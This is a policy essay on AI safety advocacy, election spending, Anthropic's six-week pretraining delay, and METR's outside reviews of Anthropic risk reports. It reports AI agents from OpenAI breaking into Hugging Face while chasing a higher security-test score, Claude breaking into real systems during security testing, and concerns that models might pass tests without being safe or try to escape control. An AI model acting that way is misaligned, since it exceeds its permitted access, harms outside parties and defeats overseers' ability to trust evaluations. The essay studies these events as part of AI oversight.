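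The philosopher Peter Singer (2026), who helped to launch the movement, defended its record in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*. He pointed to $1.4 billion that donors had given through the charity evaluator GiveWell to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. That is a good answer to the memo's claim that effective altruists put shrimp before families, but it doesn't address objections to their role in AI policy, because giving money for malaria nets doesn't entitle anyone to influence over chip exports.

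### What officials did

The federal government had already acted against Anthropic before the September campaign. The company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy could use for sabotage, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. A federal judge in California blocked these measures in March. Hegseth made his remark about effective altruism when he announced the decision, but the dispute was over the terms of use, and a company with no ties to the movement would probably have had the same dispute if it had insisted on the same limits.

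Anthropic also lost access. When some of its staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, officials advised against it because, as one told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird". Trump's circle thinks the company employs too many Democrats. Tarun Chhabra, one of its senior policy staff, had gone from CSET to Biden's National Security Council. His career gave him excellent connections under Biden but drew suspicion under Trump.

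Other decisions don't match the rhetoric. The Washington Examiner reported in July that the government had lifted export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models after the company added safeguards. In October a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting and commissioned a study of AI risks, including losing control of models. It also told Emil Michael to set up a system for reporting AI incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Michael, who had called the movement's ideas dystopian a month earlier, was now working on something that many AI safety advocates want.

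The effects on individual careers are harder to see. An office that turns down a fellow because of her links to effective altruism has no reason to say so, and she may never learn why she was rejected. People in junior government jobs are probably the most exposed, because they depend on political appointees and can't answer attacks in public.

The campaign doesn't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini reports that hostility to AI appeared to grow after it began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll for the November midterms said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote. The attacks may have contributed little to these views. AI agents had broken into outside companies that summer, and Jacob Coxon's resignation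 from Anthropic had just reached more than 100 million people. Many voters also had other worries, such as the effect of data centres on electricity bills.

### Quiet and open influence

Someone who wants a law on AI can advise officials and build relationships without advertising her aims, or she can publish her views and campaign, so that everyone knows what she wants before she gets a post. The quiet approach gives opponents less reason to organise early and lets a senator change his mind without appearing to give in to a pressure group.

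Quiet work looks like infiltration if a journalist describes it before the group does. This is likely with the indirect route because it takes so long. If there is a one in five chance each year that someone exposes a network, the chance of exposure within five years is about two in three. The yearly chance will also rise as AI becomes more important and more reporters cover it. Once exposed, the network has to respond to its opponents' account of it, often years after it could have explained itself voluntarily.

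Anthropic's handling of its links to effective altruism shows how hard that is. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she doesn't identify with the term, and Dario Amodei has insisted that he isn't a member. Both statements may be true, since the movement has no formal membership and people leave it. But the public knows about the family's ties to Open Philanthropy and the movement's early role in funding and staffing the company. Because Anthropic's leaders denied the label without explaining this history, the memo could present well-known facts as a discovery.

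Ian Hogarth took the open approach in Britain. He published his essay on "God-like AI" before ministers chose him, so nobody could accuse him of hiding his views. Openness can also keep someone from getting a job, because an official who disagrees will appoint someone else. Paul Christiano's views were also public, and some NIST staff objected to him because of them.

Discretion is different from concealment. A Senate staffer owes her boss confidentiality about the advice she gives him, and all sides expect that, but it doesn't require her to hide who pays her, which groups she belongs to or why she cares about AI. She can check whether she has been open enough by asking if her boss would be surprised to read any of this in a newspaper.

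### The charge about Anthropic's allies

In the same month as the White House memo, the Washington Examiner reported that Anthropic's allies back groups that warn about AI and present themselves as independent (Crozier, 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*). Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, made a broader charge in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), which describes a partisan class of "ostensibly neutral experts" who want companies to be required to admit outside safety evaluators. Its main example is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. The foundation calls METR Anthropic's favoured evaluator.

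The accusation would be serious if true, because people trust a warning more when it seems to come from several separate sources. If five groups share one donor, a reader who counts five independent opinions is mistaken. A donor with a stake in Anthropic could also profit from rules that slow the company's rivals.

METR answers that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it does accept free access to their models. When it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on whether the company's models might sabotage people's work, it agreed with the conclusion but published its objections to parts of the reasoning. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to work in newsrooms, says that its donors have no say in what the reporters write. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, so Hashim and Irwin, who cover AI politics there, work for a party to this dispute.

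These answers address whether donors control the groups, but not whether donors chose them for their views. Horizon's defence of its fellowship has the same gap. Groups chosen this way are less independent of one another than they look, but their warnings may still be true. Foundation for Freedom Online also criticises METR because its chief executive has supported open borders, which has nothing to do with whether METR's tests are sound. To prove that the groups mislead the public, critics would need to show that the groups hid their funding or softened a finding to benefit Anthropic.

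Anthropic could reduce suspicion by supporting evaluators that its rivals and critics also help choose. A group can also reduce suspicion by stating its funders' interests next to its claims, as academic journals require, instead of on a separate web page.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Election spending is more open because most of it goes through super PACs, which have to name their donors. These committees can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. For example, the public knows that Dario Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit of a type that usually doesn't have to name its donors.

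AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million, according to Gage. Supporters of light regulation spent $27.9 million of that, and groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million. Another tracker puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

| Network | Main donors | Aim | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost all three competitive races it chose; most wins were in safe seats |
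| Public First | Anthropic, Dario Amodei, Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for frontier AI companies, backed by both parties | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Making AI industry money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they opposed lost |

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's law on advanced AI, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future could still hope that Bores's defeat would deter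 other politicians from regulating AI.

The general election results followed party more closely than money. Democrats took control of Congress and gained more than 40 House seats. Of the nine candidates Gage lists as supported by Public First, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. Gage also counts eleven defeats among the eleven candidates that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed, but Senator Jon Husted is on both groups' lists, so there were only ten candidates. Nine of them were Republicans, so the national swing toward Democrats can explain every defeat except that of Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat.

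*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combines spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries. In the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote, the two industries had spent $74.7 million backing losers and $28.3 million backing winners. So money can't easily rescue an unpopular position. These figures are much weaker evidence that money helps a popular one, because most of the winners would probably have won without it.

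The industry lost 40 of 41 local votes on data centres, which had very little to do with super PACs, and Republicans noticed. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026), Sean Spicer, once Trump's press secretary, urged his party to pass an AI safety law to win back the issue by 2028. Two months earlier, Trump had called the danger a hoax.

### Do campaigners help insiders or endanger them?

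Campaigners can create demand for insiders' skills. A new member of Congress who promised voters they would regulate AI needs someone who can write the bill, and a former fellow with a good reputation is an obvious choice. Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 53 as a state senator. Public First gave $3 million in October to a super PAC supporting his campaign for Congress, which he won, and he now needs staff.

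Outside pressure can also strengthen people inside companies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected. Hashim and Irwin say press coverage helped provoke the objections. The employees had little formal power over Brockman's money, but the publicity made their complaints harder to ignore.

More radical campaigners may make insiders look reasonable. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg described movements with a radical wing and a moderate one. People supported the moderates more when the radicals used extreme tactics, but not when the radicals only had extreme demands. This suggests that a call to pause AI may not by itself do much to increase support for a moderate think tank.

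The participants in those experiments knew that the two wings were separate, but people in Washington often treat everyone who worries about AI as one group. Ngo compared AI safety organisations that insist on their differences to Baptists and Episcopalians, whose disputes seem small to outsiders. A Republican chief of staff who has just seen Anthropic's money help elect several Democrats to Congress may become wary of an AI fellow whose programme had nothing to do with it. Public First tried to avoid this by supporting both parties, but most of its winning candidates are Democrats.

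Insiders can also hold campaigners back. Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, claimed in 2023 that effective altruist funders wouldn't pay for public campaigns to pause AI because they feared losing their influence with AI companies. If she is right, protecting that influence kept money from a strategy that might have worked better, and looking at individual careers wouldn't reveal this harm.

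Elmore's claim is plausible but unproven. Good Ventures later stopped funding some groups close to AI safety, by some accounts partly because of the damage to its founders' reputation, so concern about appearances does affect grants. But a funder could also reject pause campaigns because it thinks they would fail or that a pause would give the lead to a less careful company. The surge of public concern in 2026 weakens the first reason, since voters were easier to reach than many insiders had assumed. Funders could answer Elmore by publishing their reasons for turning down campaigners, including any worry about access.

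## How to tell whether influence was used well

Funders can explain why they turned down a campaigner, but they will find it much harder to show that the people they did support made AI safer. Most claims of success on the indirect route come from people who took it, such as Jason Matheny, or paid for it, such as Luke Muehlhauser. They may be right, but anyone who wants to check such a claim has to ask four separate questions about the person's influence:

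- **Effect on the decision:** would the decision have been different without her?
- **Effect on the risk:** did the decision make a catastrophe less likely?
- **Legitimacy:** did she gain and use her influence honestly, and within her authority?
- **Reasonableness:** was her choice sensible given what she knew, however it turned out?

Suppose a House committee staffer writes a clause that requires companies to report any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The drafts show that nobody else had proposed it, so she changed the decision. Her boss knows who pays her and why she cares about AI, and he defends the clause in a public hearing, so her influence is legitimate. Most experts think computing power is the best available sign of a dangerous model, so her choice is reasonable. Then companies learn to build equally dangerous models with too little computing power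 to trigger the reporting rule. Officials who think the law covers these models stop looking for anything better, so her clause slightly increases the risk.

Another staffer, by contrast, might exaggerate a test result to persuade an agency to hold back a model that turns out to be more dangerous than anyone knew. He changes the decision and lowers the risk, but he deceives the agency and is right only by luck. A funder who looked only at outcomes would reward him and stop funding her.

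### Why the answers are hard to find

Many people contribute to any decision. If a committee of nine passes a bill by five votes to four, each of the five can truthfully say that it would have failed without her vote. A funder who supported all five and added up their claims would count the bill five times. If the vote is six to three, the bill would have passed without any one of the six votes, so the same method gives a total of zero.

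It makes more sense to ask how much someone changed the odds. If a bill had a 70% chance of passing with a particular staffer in the job, and a 60% chance with whoever would otherwise have held it, her counterfactual effect is a tenth of the bill's value, whether or not it passes. But hardly anyone writes down such odds at the time, and people who estimate them afterwards already know how the vote went.

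The people who know the most about how influence was used often can't discuss it. Confidentiality is one reason outsiders can't tell what a fellow contributed to the GAIN AI Act. Until 2024, OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements also discouraged former employees from describing what they had seen.

Nobody sees the harms that a good insider prevents. Suppose an AI company has a 2% risk each year that someone will steal a dangerous model, and a good security chief would halve that risk. If an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the chief is good, ten years without a theft should raise that to only about 53%, because even a useless chief had an 82% chance of seeing no thefts in that time.

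Judgments about whether influence was used well can also change over time. President Biden's executive order on AI looked like a success until Donald Trump revoked it, but part of the work survived in California's law.

People who want to prevent a catastrophe disagree about which policies would help. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants governments to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Dario Amodei is more hopeful about rules that block models above a certain level of capability until safety catches up. If an official spends five years getting Amodei's version into law, Amodei may consider her work a success, while Lifland may think she used up Congress's willingness to legislate on the weaker policy.

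The people best placed to judge an insider's work are usually her colleagues, friends or funders, who have reasons to be lenient. Strangers have less reason to be lenient but know less about her work.

### What job counts measure

Fellowship programmes mostly report numbers that are easy to collect. Horizon publishes how many fellows it has placed and how many stay in policy, and TechCongress publishes how many become congressional staff. These figures measure career capital. In the earlier formula, *pV*(2*q* − 1), they help estimate *p*, the chance that someone gets to use real influence, but not *q*, the chance that their influence lowers the risk.

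Suppose two programmes each place 100 people, and one in sixteen of them influences an important decision, making it one unit better or worse. If *q*, the probability of making it better, is 60% in one programme and 40% in the other, the expected effects are +1.25 and −1.25 units, even though the two programmes could publish identical annual reports.

A promotion can be a bad sign. James Thomson saw loyal fixers replace pessimistic experts during the Vietnam War. Similarly, a fellow who becomes a chief of staff may have been promoted partly because she never objected to anything.

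80,000 Hours has tried harder than most organisations to measure its own effect. For several years it counted "significant plan changes", cases in which its advice had led someone to change career plans, and its staff gave higher scores to the changes they expected to do more good. In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed just over 200 people it considered promising for work on the long-term future and asked what had led them to that work. Such work can show that advice or a grant changed someone's career, but it relies on the organisations' own judgement of how valuable that career is and doesn't test whether the person later made AI safer. No funder or career organisation seems to have published a study that tests this.

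The lack of such a study matters most for jobs at AI companies, because 80,000 Hours kept advertising these jobs after things had visibly gone wrong at OpenAI. When 80,000 Hours launched a video channel about AI risk in 2025, an academic who had written a report with OpenAI policy staff noticed that three of the top five jobs on its site were at frontier AI companies. All the OpenAI staff who had worked on that report had since left. The academic had the impression that some felt like "useful idiots", and suspected that the report had made OpenAI look more trustworthy than it was. The academic suggested that 80,000 Hours list such jobs separately and make people read its warnings first.

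80,000 Hours replied that it doesn't advertise jobs developing more capable models at these companies, and that it lists safety jobs only if it thinks they can make a real contribution. Other critics doubted that safety staff at AI companies do more than improve the companies' image.

The departures are good evidence that these employees couldn't change OpenAI's direction. They are weaker evidence that nobody should have gone there, since OpenAI might have been more reckless without them, and some of them used what they had learned in later jobs. But 80,000 Hours has been sending people to AI companies for years, and could learn more by asking all of them whether they stayed in safety work or moved to product teams, and whether they would advise their younger selves to refuse the job.

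### How much a success story is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an insider at an AI company is lowering the risk. The insider then reports that she has made the company safer. If she is helping, there is a 90% chance that she would say this. If she isn't, there is still a 70% chance, because most people believe in their own work and want to keep their supporters. The chance that she is helping becomes

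(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 56%

Now suppose she does something costly that other people can check, such as giving up a large bonus to get a dangerous launch postponed. If 30% of insiders who help would do this, but only 5% of those who don't, the chance becomes

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 86%

The act that requires a sacrifice is better evidence than a report of success. Helpful insiders are six times as likely as unhelpful ones to do it, but only about 1.3 times as likely to report success.

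If ten colleagues judged independently and each reported that she had helped, the chance that she had would rise from 50% to about 93%. If all ten had only heard her own account, their reports would add almost nothing to it.

An insider who never makes a sacrifice may still be doing good. With the same numbers, never making one lowers the chance that an insider is helpful only from 50% to 42%, because 70% of helpful insiders never do. An evaluator who demanded sacrifices from everyone would wrongly dismiss many people who quietly improve a company's security.

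The 86% figure also depends on the assumption that unhelpful insiders rarely make sacrifices, but people who sincerely believe in a harmful policy will give up a lot for it. If half of the unhelpful insiders are sincere and make sacrifices as often as helpful ones do, the figure drops to 63%. A sacrifice is therefore better evidence of someone's motives than of her results.

Who picked the evidence also matters. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin listed actions that fit badly with Anthropic's talk of caution. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, and a letter to Congress, which the company later walked back, blaming a misconfiguration after Claude hacked outsiders. Amodei answered with actions that had helped safety and cost Anthropic money, such as its strict safeguards against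 biological weapons and its support for California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular.

Both lists could be accurate, but neither should change an observer's mind much. Anthropic does so many things that a critic and a defender could each compile a long list whether or not the company makes the world safer. Mowshowitz adds that in several of Amodei's examples, other reasons left the company little choice. In a fairer test, observers would choose which kinds of decisions count before looking at how those decisions came out.

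### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment, which means getting models to behave as intended. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

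Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the six-week pause in pretraining, and that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay also fits Amodei's theory that a careful company can lead its rivals to be more careful. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says that after a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, the delay could affect far more than one model, and an evaluator could check by asking recruiters at those companies.

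#### Who caused the delay

As chief executive, Amodei clearly had a large part in the decision, but many other people had pushed in the same direction. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei and several of his co-founders among the signers of the July statement on pacing AI development. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a security test. Axios reported that Sam Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. By the time Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Anthropic and OpenAI had both slowed part of their training to work on safety.

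Anthropic might therefore have delayed the run under a different chief executive. Much of the credit for the delay might also belong to an engineer who had spent two years warning managers that someone could steal the model, and nobody outside the company would know about her role.

If the founders had never started Anthropic, there would have been no training run to delay. To judge whether starting it was a good use of their influence, an evaluator would have to compare today's AI industry with an industry without Anthropic, and one six-week delay provides very little evidence for that comparison.

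#### Whether it lowered the risk

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The group thought more highly of another step Anthropic is trying, a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. It predicts that keeping up this wait as AI takes over more of the research would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

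A delay can lower the risk in other ways. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, that could matter more than when the model arrives. Nobody can judge this before January, and outsiders may not be able to even then, because a company can't publish the details of its defences.

The delay could also do harm if a less careful rival gets ahead. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes this remark in a commentary on Amodei's previous essay. A small effect on Anthropic's progress makes this harm less likely and the delay a smaller sacrifice than six weeks suggests, although a late product can lose customers even if the research has barely slowed.

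The risk has probably fallen slightly, mainly because of the extra work on security and alignment. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that Anthropic's wider strategy lowers the risk, because he thinks even the most responsible company is too careless to justify the race it encourages.

#### Whether it was legitimate and reasonable

A company has the right to postpone its own product, and Amodei announced the delay openly, so this was a legitimate use of his authority. The political scientist Dave Karpf objects to the authority itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written before the delay, he accepts that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself while Amodei's company is winning the race. On this view, good private decisions by Amodei make it easier for governments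 to leave such decisions to him.

The choice was reasonable given what Anthropic knew. It believed its security and alignment weren't good enough for the next model, and waiting a few weeks was a fairly small sacrifice to improve them. But Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. If he is right, the delay was sensible but much too short.

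#### What it says about Anthropic's motives

In the summer, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted Anthropic's first proposal for a global way to slow AI. He said Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The delay is evidence against that view, but its strength depends on what Anthropic would have done anyway. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them regardless. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

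In the Bayesian example, a costly act raised the chance from 50% to 86% because unhelpful insiders would do it only 5% of the time. If a company that cared only about appearances would announce such a delay 15% of the time, because it fits the normal training cycle, the chance would rise only to 67%. Records of how Anthropic used its chips in November and December could show which number is closer to the truth.

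### What outside reviewers can find

The testing organisation METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the company's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophe from models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or training.

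If Anthropic's models are safe because they are still too weak to do great harm, low risk in 2026 doesn't show that its safety staff have succeeded. The same staff using the same methods could fail with a stronger model.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than someone who had read only that report would conclude.

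But the reviewers had to rely entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could also have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. METR had more to review in 2025, when Anthropic gave it other material besides drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

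METR had far more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was published in November and drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic had publicly described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it was more reassuring than the private numbers.

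Outside review can also lead a company to investigate itself more thoroughly. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of its security tests, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts. Staff came across the missed transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

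According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff have since 15 October had nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as its own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The METR staff may be able to tell whether the company really delayed its training run and what it did with the time.

Access doesn't make METR fully independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. Karpf (2026), in the newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank supervisors are effective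 because the government can punish the bank, while METR can't punish anyone.

These objections count more against treating METR as a regulator than against believing its findings. METR has published conclusions that embarrassed Anthropic, which a captured reviewer would be less likely to do. The more basic limit is scientific, because even six honest people with full access could reach the wrong answer. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that good scores may mean only that a model has learned to pass the tests.

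METR also assesses the company as a whole, so its reviews can't show whether one employee made a difference.

### Better ways to check

An evaluator can trace a document through its drafts. If the first version of a bill covered only models on sale to the public, and a fellow's comments came before the version that added models that companies use internally, her comments probably led to the addition. Drafts can mislead, because junior staff often write down what their bosses have already decided. Emails and meeting notes from the same week can help show whose idea it was. Offices could protect confidentiality by letting a researcher read these records after five years, with names removed from anything published.

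Opponents are useful witnesses because they have no reason to flatter. A lobbyist who fought the fellow's clause may remember exactly who persuaded the committee to keep it. But opponents also have reasons to exaggerate. The White House memo, for example, made effective altruists look far more powerful than most of them would claim to be. An evaluator should ask opponents about specific meetings and changes of wording, then check the drafts for those changes.

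Comparing similar offices can show what would have happened without a fellow. The fairest comparison is between offices that got a fellow and offices that wanted one but narrowly missed out, since both were already interested in AI. However, Congress is too small to detect modest effects this way. Suppose 10% of offices without a fellow get an AI amendment adopted, and a fellow raises that to 15%. A study would need about 680 offices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, and Congress has only 535 voting members. If fellows doubled the rate to 20%, about 200 offices in each group would be enough, but Horizon and TechCongress together would still need years of placements to reach that number. Experts would also have to judge whether the amendments were any good, because the study would show only that fellows produce more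 of them.

People can also state their goals in advance. Before starting a job at an AI company, a safety researcher could write down three changes she hopes to see within two years and how likely each would be without her, and leave the list with someone outside the company. This would stop her from later claiming credit for whatever went well, though it would also tempt her to choose easy goals. Companies can state their plans in advance too. Steven Adler, who left OpenAI's safety staff and co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Anthropic's promise to extend its delay would meet that standard if the company told METR beforehand which results would count as satisfactory.

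An organization's reported successes are easier to believe when it also publishes its failures. Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 disclosed that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The report also raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought somewhat better of the company for admitting so much, provided it was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

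Funders and fellowship programmes could address that doubt by letting someone else choose the cases. Horizon, for example, could ask an outside researcher to pick 20 of its first 80 fellows at random and describe what each of them did, including any who left policy or changed nothing. The researcher's fee should not depend on what she finds, and Horizon should agree in advance that it can correct errors but not stop publication.
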